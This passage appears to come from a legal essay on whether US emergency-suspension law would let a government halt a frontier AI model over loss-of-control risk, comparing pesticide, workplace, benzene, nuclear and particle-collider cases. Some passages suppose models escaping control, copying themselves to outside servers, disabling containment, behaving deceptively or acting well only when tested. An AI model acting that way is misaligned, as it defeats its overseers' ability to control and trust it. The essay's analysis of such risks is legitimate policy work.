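EPA had animal tests in which a contaminant in both products harmed the offspring of monkeys and rats at very low doses. It also had a new study from Oregon, where nine women had blamed forest spraying for their miscarriages.

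The researchers used hospital records from 1972 to 1977 to compare miscarriages per live birth in the sprayed coastal region with those in a region on the state's eastern border. The rate was significantly higher in the sprayed region. It peaked in June and was correlated with the amount of spraying two or three months earlier. The researchers warned that a correlation does not necessarily show a cause. They had counted only women treated in hospital, and Dow argued that doctors in the sprayed region might send more patients to hospital.

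In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979), Judge James Harvey of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan worked out what counted as an emergency by comparing the act's procedures to court orders. He compared cancellation to a permanent injunction, suspension to a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial is over, and emergency suspension to a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within hours. Because an emergency suspension only has to last until the suspension hearing ends, Harvey asked whether serious harm was substantially likely during the three or four months the hearing would take.

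He listed five matters to examine:

- how serious the harm would be
- how soon it threatened
- how probable it was
- what the public would gain from continued use in the meantime
- what information the agency had when it decided

Harvey refused to suspend the ban. Spraying was due to begin in March, and Dow offered no hard data to support its criticisms of the study, though some were serious. He said he reached this result "with great reluctance" and would not have issued the ban himself on the same evidence.

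If the judge followed *Harvey*, a developer fighting an emergency halt would have to show that the government's conclusion had no real foundation. Pointing out flaws in the government's tests would not be enough. But *Harvey* gave weight to EPA's own reading of "emergency". Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would have to define the word independently, though the judge could still use the comparison with court orders.

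A later emergency suspension failed because the danger was seasonal. In October 1986 EPA banned dinoseb, another weedkiller, over evidence that it might cause sterility and birth defects. Farmers in the Pacific Northwest sued. In *Love v. Thomas* (1988), Judge Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit pointed out that they would not spray the crops in question until March or April, so EPA could have held a hearing first. The agency had given its economists about two weeks to study nearly a hundred crops, and they no longer had enough staff when they reached peas and beans.

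Kozinski accused EPA of "suspending first and asking questions later". He also said that when human health was imminently threatened, the agency could act without studying every regional economy.

A government that halted a model in October because of a release planned for April would have the same problem if the danger came only from the release. It would have a much better case if the developer was already running the model on its own systems and the danger came from that use.

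### An emergency order with no known victims

EPA's most recent emergency suspension is a closer parallel, because the agency relied on laboratory tests and estimated exposure. In August 2024 it stopped all use of DCPA, a weedkiller for crops such as broccoli and onions. This was its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years (Crowell & Moring, *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*).

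EPA's *Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products* (2024) relied mainly on a study of pregnant rats. The fetuses had altered thyroid hormone levels at a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, while their mothers showed no thyroid harm at ten times that dose. EPA estimated that a worker handling the product could receive up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. Similar hormone changes in a human fetus can cause low birth weight and lasting damage to the brain.

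The order did not depend on finding an injured child. EPA explained that the damage might not be obvious at birth, and that doctors who found it later would be unlikely to connect it with a pesticide. The agency assumed that cancellation hearings would take at least 18 months and a suspension hearing about four months, and pregnant women would be exposed throughout.

The manufacturer, AMVAC, had already stopped selling the product. EPA decided this was not enough because growers still had stocks, the agency could not enforce the company's promise to stop sales, and the company could resume them at any time.

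An AI developer that offered to pause a model voluntarily might face the last two objections. The first of these would be weaker for a hosted model, since the developer can switch it off for everyone at once, and much stronger if the developer had published the weights, because other people would have their own copies.

EPA also weighed the costs. It estimated that growers of crops such as kale and bok choy could lose up to 20 percent of their gross revenue, but it expected almost no effect on consumers. An agency halting a widely used AI model would find it harder to claim that consumers would be almost unaffected.

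AMVAC could argue that the delay undercut EPA's claim of an emergency. EPA received the rat study in August 2022 and finished its exposure assessment in May 2023, so it had known both the harmful dose and the likely exposure for about 15 months before it declared the emergency. It spent much of that time discussing safer uses with the company. No court decided whether the delay mattered, because EPA cancelled the registrations in October 2024 after receiving requests for voluntary cancellation.

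The order helps a government worried about AI because it accepts that an emergency can exist without a record of injuries. But EPA had a harmful dose, measured in the rat study, that it could compare with real workers' exposure. Officials who fear loss of control have no comparable measurement. They can report how often a model tried to escape in a test, but they also need a reason to think it would have the same opportunity in ordinary use and take it.

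### How risk adds up during a proceeding

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each month of escaping its developer's control. The chance that it does not escape in six months is 0.99⁶, or about 94.1 percent, so the risk over a six-month proceeding is about 5.9 percent. Over two years, the risk is about 21 percent. In general, if the monthly chance is *p* and the proceeding lasts *n* months, the risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

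| Monthly chance | 45 days | 4 months | 6 months | 18 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 16.5% | 21.4% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 18.5% | 26.5% | 60.3% | 70.8% |

The columns correspond roughly to different legal tests. A judge following the 1972 pesticide decision would look at the last two, and one applying Harvey's test for an emergency would look at four months. A judge who counted only the harm during the order would look at 45 days for a provisional order under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. For a model with a 1 percent monthly risk, the government's figure could range from 1.5 to 21 percent, depending on the period the judge chose.

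The invented model is simpler than a real one would be. Its monthly risk is constant, whereas a real model's risk could rise when the developer gives it new tools and fall when the developer improves the monitoring. The months are also independent, so a safe first month doesn't change the risk in the second. A real developer would argue that six safe months are evidence of a lower risk.

The calculation also makes it easier for slow agencies to claim an emergency. If the ordinary procedure takes two years instead of six months, the same model looks more than three times as dangerous. A court might accept this where Congress created the delay, but it should be less willing to do so where the agency could have worked faster.

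### Grave danger and necessity at work

The law on workplace safety is stricter. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency standard without public consultation if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is "necessary" to protect them. It must replace the standard with a permanent one within six months.

In November 1983 OSHA cut the permitted level of asbestos in workplace air from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre to 0.5. It estimated that six months at the lower level would eventually save 210 lives, or 80 not counting workers whose employers were breaking the old limit.

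The Fifth Circuit struck the standard down in *Asbestos Information Association/North America v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1984). The judges were willing to accept OSHA's view that 80 lives at risk would be a grave danger, and they repeated that a safety agency does not have to wait for deaths. But they found two faults with the standard.

OSHA's records did not support its estimate of how many lives the new limit would save. Most of those lives were in drywall construction, where about three quarters of workers already breathed air cleaner than the limit required. Correcting for those workers lowered the estimate to about 40. The judges also distrusted the method, because OSHA had applied studies of long-term exposure to a six-month period, one-ninetieth of a 45-year working life.

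OSHA also had not shown that the standard was necessary. Most employers would have complied by handing out respirators, which other rules already required in many of the same workplaces. OSHA could have saved some of those lives by enforcing the rules it had.

OSHA had asked the court to count the benefits over at least a year. The judges refused because the standard could last only six months under the statute, and they added that OSHA could not use emergency powers as a "stop-gap measure" whenever ordinary rulemaking was slow. But they held that an agency can still declare an emergency over a danger it has known about for years, although its earlier inaction may count as evidence that there is no emergency.

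This would be a problem for a government trying to halt an AI model. If officials relied on a forecast of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from AI over the next ten years, the chance in any six months would be about 0.5 percent, assuming the risk was spread evenly. A judge could object, as the asbestos judges did, that a long-term estimate is weak evidence of the risk over a short period. The forecast would also cover AI in general, not the model in question.

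The necessity test would further reduce the benefit of a halt. If the developer could lower the monthly risk from 1 percent to 0.4 percent by cutting the model's internet access and adding human checks, the remaining risk over six months would be about 2.4 percent. The government could count only that 2.4 percent as the halt's benefit, rather than the full 5.9 percent, because a less drastic order would have removed the rest.

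The asbestos court reviewed the evidence more closely than a court normally would under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, because the workplace statute requires "substantial evidence". A court might uphold a halt on weaker evidence under a statute with the usual test.

The same court was harsher in 2021, when OSHA required employers with at least 100 staff to make them either get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take weekly tests and wear masks. In *BST Holdings, L.L.C. v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (2021), the Fifth Circuit noted that OSHA had issued ten emergency standards in fifty years, and that only one of the six challenged in court had survived.

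The court suspended the vaccination rule partly because the rule treated very different workers alike, such as a security guard alone on a night shift and a meatpacker in a crowded plant. The judges doubted that the virus was a grave danger to most of the workers covered. They also asked why OSHA had taken nearly two months to respond to an emergency, when the pandemic had already lasted nearly two years.

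Later courts limited the importance of the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. A Sixth Circuit panel lifted the suspension in December 2021 and found OSHA's claim of grave danger well supported. The Supreme Court blocked the rule again in January 2022, but mainly because it thought Congress had given OSHA power over workplace hazards, not public health in general. It did not adopt the Fifth Circuit's account of grave danger.

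The criticism of the rule's breadth could still help a developer. If an order stopped a model from running anywhere because testers saw it misbehave with internet access, the developer could ask why the order also covered researchers studying the model on a computer with no outside connection.

### Danger without immediate closure

Some laws let officials act against a danger without calling it imminent. The Clean Air Act once allowed EPA to regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. EPA used this power in 1973 to reduce the lead in petrol over several years. Manufacturers argued that the word "will" required proof of actual harm.

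In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument by five votes to four. The majority explained that a hurricane endangers a town even if the storm turns away and nobody is hurt. "Endanger" therefore covered a significant risk of harm, which the judges assessed by weighing probability and severity together. The more severe the harm, the less likely it had to be to satisfy the statute. The following year, Congress adopted a similar approach when it rewrote the provision to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

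Part of this reasoning applies well to AI. The majority noted that new technologies can create hazards nobody has encountered, so a regulator may have little or no data. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quoted that passage at length when it upheld the ban on 2,4,5-T. A government lawyer defending an AI halt would almost certainly quote it too.

But *Ethyl* was about whether EPA could regulate at all. The companies could comment before the rule took effect, and refiners had years to adjust. The decision would support ordinary limits on a dangerous model more directly than an order to shut it down immediately.

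*Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975) shows how wide that gap can be. Reserve processed iron ore on the shore of Lake Superior and dumped about 67,000 tons of waste rock into the water every day. Asbestos-like fibres from the waste reached the air around the plant and the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. In April 1974 a trial judge ordered the plant to close immediately. An appeals panel suspended his order two days later.

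The full Eighth Circuit agreed that the discharges endangered public health. Asbestos was known to cause cancer in workers who inhaled it, and the judges considered it reasonable to fear the same effect at lower doses. But the evidence did not show that anyone near the plant had been harmed, and nobody could say how likely harm was. The court therefore gave Reserve a reasonable time to stop the air pollution and move its waste to land. It also considered that closing the plant would put around 3,000 people out of work and that the company could fix the problem. Reserve kept dumping in the lake until 1980.

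A developer would argue that loss of control is the same sort of case, because the fear is reasonable, the probability is unknown and engineers can work on the problem. On that view, a court should accept a deadline for better safeguards but reject an immediate halt.

The government would have two good answers. First, the judges in *Reserve Mining* were choosing the remedy themselves, whereas a judge reviewing an agency's halt would ask only whether the agency's choice was lawful and reasonable. Second, the fibres in Lake Superior built up gradually, so the court could monitor the harm and stop it, but delaying a halt on a model that might escape could mean losing the chance to stop the model at all.

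### When a model becomes a present danger

In the pesticide cases, the question is when people are exposed. For AI, that depends on the danger, because people can be exposed to loss of control much earlier than to misuse by customers.

During training, the model usually runs on the developer's own computers. If it can't reach outside systems, a judge might treat the danger as the Ninth Circuit treated dinoseb in October, when there was still time for a hearing. The government would have a stronger case if the model had live internet access during training, or if testers had found it interfering with the systems meant to contain it. The government could also argue that the finished weights would attract thieves, but that danger comes from people and requires different evidence.

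Internal use may be the most dangerous stage for loss of control. Before any customer has heard of a model, its developer might let it write the company's software, run experiments and hold passwords to the company's computers. The model would then have the access and opportunity to avoid supervision. If the evidence is good, a court should readily call this danger present, because an escape could harm people even if the model has no customers. But the developer would hold most of that evidence, and an agency acting in a hurry might not have it.

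Release exposes the public to misuse, which was the government's stated concern in June. It may also increase the risk of losing control, since more copies run with less supervision. A hosted model is easier to recall than a pesticide that growers already have. Publishing the weights permanently removes that advantage, so the danger from an open release becomes present no later than publication.

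Misalignment alone is probably not enough to show imminence at any stage, because the pesticide tests require at least the first dangerous step towards serious harm to be likely within the relevant period.

### Whether irreversible harm counts as imminent

A government could argue that an irreversible catastrophe justifies an emergency halt even if the catastrophe is not near. The existing tests give this argument only partial support. Harvey listed seriousness and immediacy as separate matters. EPA did the same for DCPA, discussing lifelong damage to children under seriousness and current exposure under immediacy. A temporary restraining order likewise requires harm that is both immediate and irreparable.

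A court could still reasonably call a distant harm imminent if an irreversible step will soon remove the last chance to prevent it. Suppose a developer will publish a model's weights on Friday, and officials have strong evidence that people will use them to cause a disaster in about three years. No order issued after Friday can recall the copies, so this week is the last chance to prevent the disaster.

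Suppose the same disaster could come from a model the developer runs on its own servers and can reliably switch off. The harm would be just as terrible, but there is no emergency yet, because officials could hold a six-month hearing and still act in time. The government would have to show why waiting could remove its ability to act, for instance because the model might copy itself or disable the controls.

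The developer can claim irreversible losses too. Customers may move to a rival and never return, and a halted model may be obsolete by the time a court restores it. Those losses deserve weight, but they are smaller than a catastrophe, and a judge would probably decide the case on how well the government had shown the danger.

### How strictly to read the word

The first argument for reading "imminent" loosely is that an unnecessary halt is easier to reverse than a loss of control. Officials can lift the halt after a few weeks, but they may not be able to recover an escaped model. Loss of control might also give little warning, particularly if the model behaves deceptively, so if a court required evidence that a crisis was approaching, that evidence might arrive too late. The D.C. Circuit refused to limit imminence to a crisis for a related reason, which is that serious harm can occur before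 a legal dispute is resolved.

Strict readers worry that emergency orders would displace the ordinary procedure. If every capable model carries some small risk every month, and every small risk is imminent, the government can treat the whole industry as a permanent emergency. Developers would then lose the hearing in which they could correct mistakes about their own models, and officials would rely on untested evidence, which is more likely to be wrong. The Fifth Circuit said it would accept risk calculations more readily after the public had had a chance to examine them. Judges may also become more sceptical of real emergencies if the government declares emergencies too often.

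Courts can sometimes order an agency to act faster without requiring emergency action. In a 1983 case about ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, the D.C. Circuit refused to make OSHA issue an emergency standard but ordered it to finish the ordinary one quickly, according to ELR's *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Auchter* (1983). That remedy would be less useful for an AI model that could escape next week.

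The reading of "imminent" that the pesticide cases support is probably the better one for AI. It allows the injury to be years away, which answers the main worry of those who want a loose test. It also requires a substantial likelihood that, before an ordinary proceeding could end, the model will do something dangerous or officials will lose the chance to stop it. Good evidence that a particular model is already trying to escape and has a realistic way to do it could meet that requirement, but a general fear about future AI would not.

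Congress could narrow the disagreement by setting a deadline for the ordinary procedure. If a developer were entitled to a hearing and a decision within 30 days, the hypothetical model's risk during that time would be about 1 percent, and the government would have to explain why it could not wait a month. Without a deadline, the two sides would first have to argue about how long the ordinary procedure would take.

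## How courts treat a probability with no accidents behind it

A 1 percent monthly chance of escape cannot be calculated from past escapes, because nobody has a record of any. The developer would probably begin by pointing out that its models have run for years without causing a catastrophe. The strength of that evidence depends on how many comparable trials there have been and how small a risk the court cares about.

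### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers give a model 300 separate chances to copy itself to an outside server, and it never does. If the probability of it doing so were *p* each time, the probability that it would never do so in 300 trials would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. If *p* were any higher, the testers would have had a more than 95 percent chance of seeing the model copy itself at least once.

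Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to estimate the highest plausible risk of an event that has not yet occurred. After *n* independent trials without the event, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty such trials rule out only a risk above roughly 10 percent, and ruling out a risk above one in a million would take about three million trials.

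The rule gives only an upper limit on the risk. A government lawyer could not tell a judge that 300 clean trials show a 1 percent risk, because the true rate might be zero. An older method, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of an event in the next trial at 1 in 302, but only if one assumes before the trials that every possible rate is equally likely. Two honest experts with different starting assumptions could draw different estimates from the same tests.

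The rule also works only if the chance is the same in every trial and the trials are independent. Testers who repeat one prompt 300 times may learn little more than they would from a few attempts. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, all 300 results may be misleading in the same way.

Three hundred clean trials of last year's model limit the estimated risk for that model only. Its successor may be able to do things it could not, since developers usually build new models to add capabilities. A company that had released 30 models without a disaster therefore could not claim even the 10 percent ceiling for the thirty-first. Its record would still be some evidence of safety, particularly if the new model was only slightly more capable and ran under the same monitoring, but a judge would have to ask how similar it was to the earlier ones.

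A record without accidents is even weaker evidence of safety when the disaster would kill everyone, because anyone alive to review the record would find no such disaster in it, however likely one had been.

### One in a billion and one in a thousand

The developer therefore can't prove that the risk is tiny, and the government can't point to an accident. US courts have faced a similar problem with chemicals known to be harmful at high doses that might also be harmful at low ones.

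Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and solvents, causes leukaemia in heavily exposed workers. In 1977 OSHA, the workplace safety agency, issued an emergency standard to cut the permitted level in air from 10 parts per million to 1, but the Fifth Circuit blocked it before it took effect. OSHA made the same cut in 1978.

OSHA had little evidence that anyone was at risk at 10 parts per million, and the U.S. Supreme Court later called that evidence "sketchy at best". The agency thought it did not need more, because as a matter of policy it presumed that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise. It then set the limit as low as industry could manage. When it invited public comments, it asked whether 1 part per million was achievable, but not whether 10 was dangerous.

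In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute et al* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the Court struck the limit down. No opinion had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main one, which held that OSHA first had to find that benzene posed a significant risk under existing workplace conditions. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

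Stevens largely left OSHA to judge risks in the wide range between those figures. He also said the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

Under a similar statute, a government defending an AI halt would need a positive finding about the risk. It could not safely rely on the lack of proof that the model was safe. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably have required such a finding too, since the risk had to be "material". A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act could reverse the burden of proof.

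OSHA also had an advantage that an AI regulator would lack, because it knew that benzene had given people leukaemia. It had to use evidence from high doses to estimate the risk at low ones. Officials who fear loss of control have to extrapolate from small, contained incidents to a disaster that nobody has seen.

Stevens's examples also fit catastrophes poorly because they describe the danger to one person. If an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody, each person's risk of death would also be one in a million, which falls in the gap between his examples. But with about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be around 8,000. The benzene limit would have reduced exposure for about 35,000 workers, and a one-in-a-million risk to each of them implies 0.035 expected deaths. A judge who looked only at individual odds would treat those two risks as equal.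 The better reading is that the number of people exposed counts towards significance. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in *Ethyl* when it weighed severity against probability.

### Predictions about events nobody has seen

Courts reviewing nuclear waste policy had to consider a danger that lay almost entirely in the future. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide how much the permanent burial of waste should count against a new power plant, although no permanent burial site existed. It told its licensing boards to assume that the buried waste would never leak.

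The D.C. Circuit rejected this "zero release" assumption because it prevented doubts about burial from affecting a decision on any plant. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges should generally defer most.

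The commission had predicted safety, but a government could also cite O'Connor's reasoning to support a prediction of danger. The details of the case would help the government less, because the commission had held years of proceedings and had openly discussed how water might reach the waste, including through an earthquake fault, a meteor strike or human digging. It also used the assumption for a limited purpose, as one entry in a table of environmental effects, and deliberately overestimated the release of radioactive gas elsewhere in that table. A developer would point out that an emergency halt usually has no such history of hearings, and that the disputed prediction would be the whole basis of the order.

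The commission lost in *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). The country still had no permanent burial site for used nuclear fuel, so the commission concluded that plants could safely store it on site for 60 years after their licences expired. The D.C. Circuit set that decision aside.

One of the dangers was a fire in the pools where plants store the fuel. The commission had found such a fire very unlikely and had not examined its consequences. The judges held that an agency generally must examine both the probability of a harm and its consequences. It may leave out the consequences only if the harm is so remote and speculative that its probability is effectively zero.

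The commission had also relied on the fact that earlier leaks from the pools had done little harm. The judges thought this was weak evidence about leaks during decades of additional storage. An AI developer relying on the record of its older models would face much the same objection.

A government frightened of AI is more likely to make the opposite mistake from the commission's, describing the catastrophe at length but saying almost nothing about its probability. The 2012 decision would not directly govern a halt, because it applied an environmental statute that requires agencies to study the effects of their own projects. But the arbitrary-and-capricious test requires an agency to consider every important aspect of the problem, and the probability of the feared event is plainly one.

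The agency does not need a precise number. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that the commission could not refuse to study a terrorist attack on a fuel storage site merely because it could not quantify the risk. The same court later accepted the Energy Department's study of possible terrorism at a California laboratory for dangerous germs, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012). The department had considered a direct attack and theft by an outsider or an employee.

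Officials could study an AI model in a similar way, by describing how it might escape, which safeguards it would have to defeat, and which of those steps testers had already seen it take. A judge could check that reasoning more easily than a bare claim that the risk was 2 percent.

### The collider lawsuits

Courts have come closest to judging an allegedly world-ending technology in a group of lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes particles together in a 27-kilometre underground ring near Geneva. CERN, the European physics laboratory that runs the collider, was preparing to start it in 2008 when a few critics warned that the collisions might create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth.

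CERN's defence relied partly on the long record of harmless natural collisions like those planned for its collider. Cosmic rays have caused them in the atmosphere since the Earth formed. Physicists also pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that could not exist if the feared black holes destroyed them. These stars are particularly good evidence because astronomers would still be around to notice if they were missing. AI developers have no similar evidence because advanced AI models have no long-running natural equivalent.

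#### Hawaii

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in March 2008 over the Large Hadron Collider. They claimed that it could cause disaster by creating a black hole, by starting a reaction that would turn the planet into "strange" matter, or by producing a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, that would set off another reaction. They argued that US agencies had helped build the collider without preparing the environmental study that federal law requires for major federal actions.

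In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case without deciding whether the Large Hadron Collider was dangerous. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor found this too little money and control to make the collider a major federal action. She remarked that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she considered it a matter for the political process. The plaintiffs could not rely on the precautionary principle either, which says authorities may act against a serious risk before science has settled whether it is real. Gillmor refused to apply European statements of the principle because they were not part of US law.

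In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because the plaintiff Wagner lacked standing. He needed to show a "credible threat of harm", but had shown at most that CERN's experiments might have bad consequences. The court also found that the US government's failure to produce a study would not have caused the end of the world, and that an order against the government would not have stopped CERN. The decision is three pages long and sets no precedent.

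#### Germany

A German citizen living in Zurich went further. She asked the courts of Germany, a CERN member, to make the government seek a limit on the collider's energy until experiments had disproved the warnings. In her worst case, the planet would be destroyed in less than five years.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected her complaint on 18 February 2010 (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010), although it began with principles quite favourable to her. A danger derived only from theory may, in exceptional cases, count as an interference with the right to life. The greater the potential harm, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. If a scientific project might cause harm of "apocalyptic" extent, current science must rule out that outcome for all practical purposes.

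She lost because she had not explained how the disaster would happen. The judges set several conditions that a warning must meet before the state has to act on it:

- It has to be coherent and cannot rest on a general distrust of physics.
- It has to deal with the arguments against it, at a reasonable level of expertise.
- Its supporting ideas cannot contradict the established knowledge of the field. Some of hers were unpublished, and nobody had worked them out even in outline.
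- Other people must be able to check the proposed chain of causes independently.

She could not meet these conditions by telling the government to prove her wrong or by pointing to the size of the disaster. The judges worried that otherwise anyone could block any research project by inventing a catastrophe. A news report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), translated the main criticism as a failure to give "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen.

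The European Court of Human Rights also refused to block the collider's launch in 2008, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*. The German complainant later lost in a regional court in Münster, which found no evidence against CERN's safety reports (*German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2012). By then the collider had been running for more than two years, but still well below its full planned energy, so its clean record did not strictly cover the higher-energy collisions still to come.

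#### Who is asking for what

All these people wanted judges to stop something that governments had decided was safe. An agency that had halted an AI model would want judges to leave its decision alone, so the deference that defeated the collider's critics would help the agency. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that the executive's job is to weigh scientific opinions and that courts only check how it has done so. If the German government had carefully analysed the risk and reached the opposite conclusion, the same principle would have made that conclusion hard to challenge.

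The agency would still have to explain its decision. Its lawyers could not defend a halt by arguing, as the complainant did, that nobody had ruled out the catastrophe.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht also contrasted the collider with nuclear reactors. Everyone agreed that reactors hold lethal radioactivity, and the argument was about whether engineers could contain it. In the collider case, the government denied that there was any danger to contain. Loss of control of an AI model falls between the two. Developers accept that some models can write working attack code and have evaded restrictions, but they may deny that this could lead to a catastrophe. AI researchers are also divided, whereas most of the physicists who studied the black-hole scenario considered it impossible. A government could therefore meet the German conditions more easily than the collider's critics could, provided its evidence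 concerned the particular model.

### An expected-loss calculation

A judge might hope to avoid arguments about coherence by multiplying the probability of the disaster by the loss it would cause. Judge Richard Posner, of the federal appeals court in Chicago, tried this in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). His example was an older collider on Long Island, which some feared might produce strange matter that would destroy the planet.

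Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, examined Posner's figures. Posner valued a human life at only $50,000 because people pay little to avoid tiny risks. He multiplied this by six billion people and doubled the result to allow for future generations, which gave $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. He put the chance of disaster at one in ten million a year for ten years. Johnson then repeated the calculation with slightly different guesses.

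| | Posner | Johnson's version |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the research | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of building and running the collider | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Chance of extinction over ten years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Loss if it happens | $500 trillion | $180 trillion |
| Expected loss | $0.5 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Net result | −$0.1 billion | +$1.1 billion |

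The experiment appears not worth running on Posner's figures but an excellent investment on Johnson's. Posner admitted that he chose his figure for the yearly research benefit arbitrarily, and Johnson's is just as arbitrary. The probability matters just as much. With Posner's other numbers unchanged, the experiment would break even if the chance of the feared harm over ten years were one in 1.25 million instead of one in a million, and nobody can measure such a risk that precisely.

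The estimated value of the loss varies even more. Johnson also tried $5 million per life, a figure economists had drawn from the extra pay for dangerous jobs, which gives a loss of $30 quadrillion and an expected loss of $30 billion. He then counted every future year of human life until the Sun expands and destroys the Earth, and arrived at $3.87 septillion. He noted that American injury law generally awards nothing for death itself, so a perverse lawyer could argue that an instant end of the world would cost nothing.

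Some people would say that no sum could make up for human extinction, so the loss is infinite. The calculation then stops working, because any probability above zero, even one in a trillion, gives an infinite expected loss. Only a probability of exactly zero would allow the project to proceed, and statisticians advise against assigning zero to anything that is logically possible. Any speculation about the end of the world would therefore be enough to stop any activity.

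The developer could also speculate that the halted model might have found the cure for a disease that will otherwise kill everyone. Both sides would then have an infinite expected loss, and subtracting one from the other gives no answer.

Judges have occasionally used language that leads towards this trap. In 1946 a railway company in Kentucky asked a court to stop a coal mine from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above the track. The Sixth Circuit agreed, although a slide that hit a passing train was unlikely. It wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Read literally, that would forbid the railway from running trains, which also carries some risk of death. Johnson thinks the language fits the collider very well, but the railway feared a much more ordinary harm. Everyone knew that landslides happen, and the trial judge had found some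 slipping of the mountain possible and even probable.

The calculation is more useful for finding how much a halt must reduce the risk to be justified. Suppose a halt costs $1 billion and the feared disaster would cost $10 trillion. The halt is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than one in 10,000. A judge can't find the true probability this way, but can see how small a risk the government is treating as enough and ask whether its evidence supports even that. Under the rule of three, the developer would need to reply with about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to exclude a risk of that size. A company could run that many automated tests, but they would be weak evidence unless they closely resembled real use.

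### Remedies from the scholars

Johnson concluded that judges should stop trying to settle the physics and study the physicists. He proposed four lines of inquiry:

- whether the underlying theory is too new to rely on
- whether the particular safety work may contain errors
- whether group loyalty or wishful thinking has affected the experts
- whether they have something to gain

He thought CERN did poorly on the first. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, new theories suggested that CERN's collider might. CERN then argued that any black holes would evaporate, but by 2008 it had replaced that argument with one based on observations of stars.

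*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, divides the chance of disaster into two parts, the chance if the safety argument is sound and the chance if it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake alone contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. A very small official probability therefore reflects the report's model more than the actual risk.

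Judges are used to assessing bias and careless work, so they could apply Johnson's method to an AI case without learning how the model works. A developer that had repeatedly withdrawn its safety claims would look less reliable, and every developer gains financially from a finding of safety. But a judge could find an assurance untrustworthy and still not know how dangerous the model is. Johnson therefore goes too far in proposing that a judge could order a halt on any one of the four grounds. The method works better as a test of whose evidence to believe, and the government's own testers should have to pass it too.

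Adrian Vermeule of Harvard Law School would have courts defer more to agencies. *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015) considers decisions for which nobody can state a probability. An agency may then have a good reason to choose something but no good reason to prefer one option over another. Vermeule argued that courts should accept the agency's choice, because no better reason exists. He thought judges should instead check whether the agency had made enough effort to find information that might have reduced the uncertainty, and that they should often defer on that question too.

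This would protect many AI halts, and equally a decision not to halt. But an agency might call a question unknowable because it had not investigated. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court said that an agency cannot justify a decision merely by reciting "substantial uncertainty". For an AI model, a week of further testing might well answer part of the question. Vermeule's argument is strongest once officials have done the tests that time allowed and the experts still disagree.

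Cass Sunstein has criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle because action and inaction can both be dangerous, so a rule against all serious risks would forbid everything. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he nevertheless defended a narrower principle for catastrophes. When regulators can't assign probabilities, they may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcome, as people do when they buy insurance. They still have to consider the precaution's burdens and any dangers it creates. Under this approach, a two-week pause on one model would be far easier to defend than an indefinite ban. But a judge could not use Sunstein's principle to decide which worst cases deserve attention.

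### A minimum standard of plausibility

The German conditions help with that question. The United States once had a comparable rule for environmental studies. From 1986 until the government withdrew it in 2025, agencies had to consider catastrophic effects even if they were unlikely, as long as the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and was not "pure conjecture".

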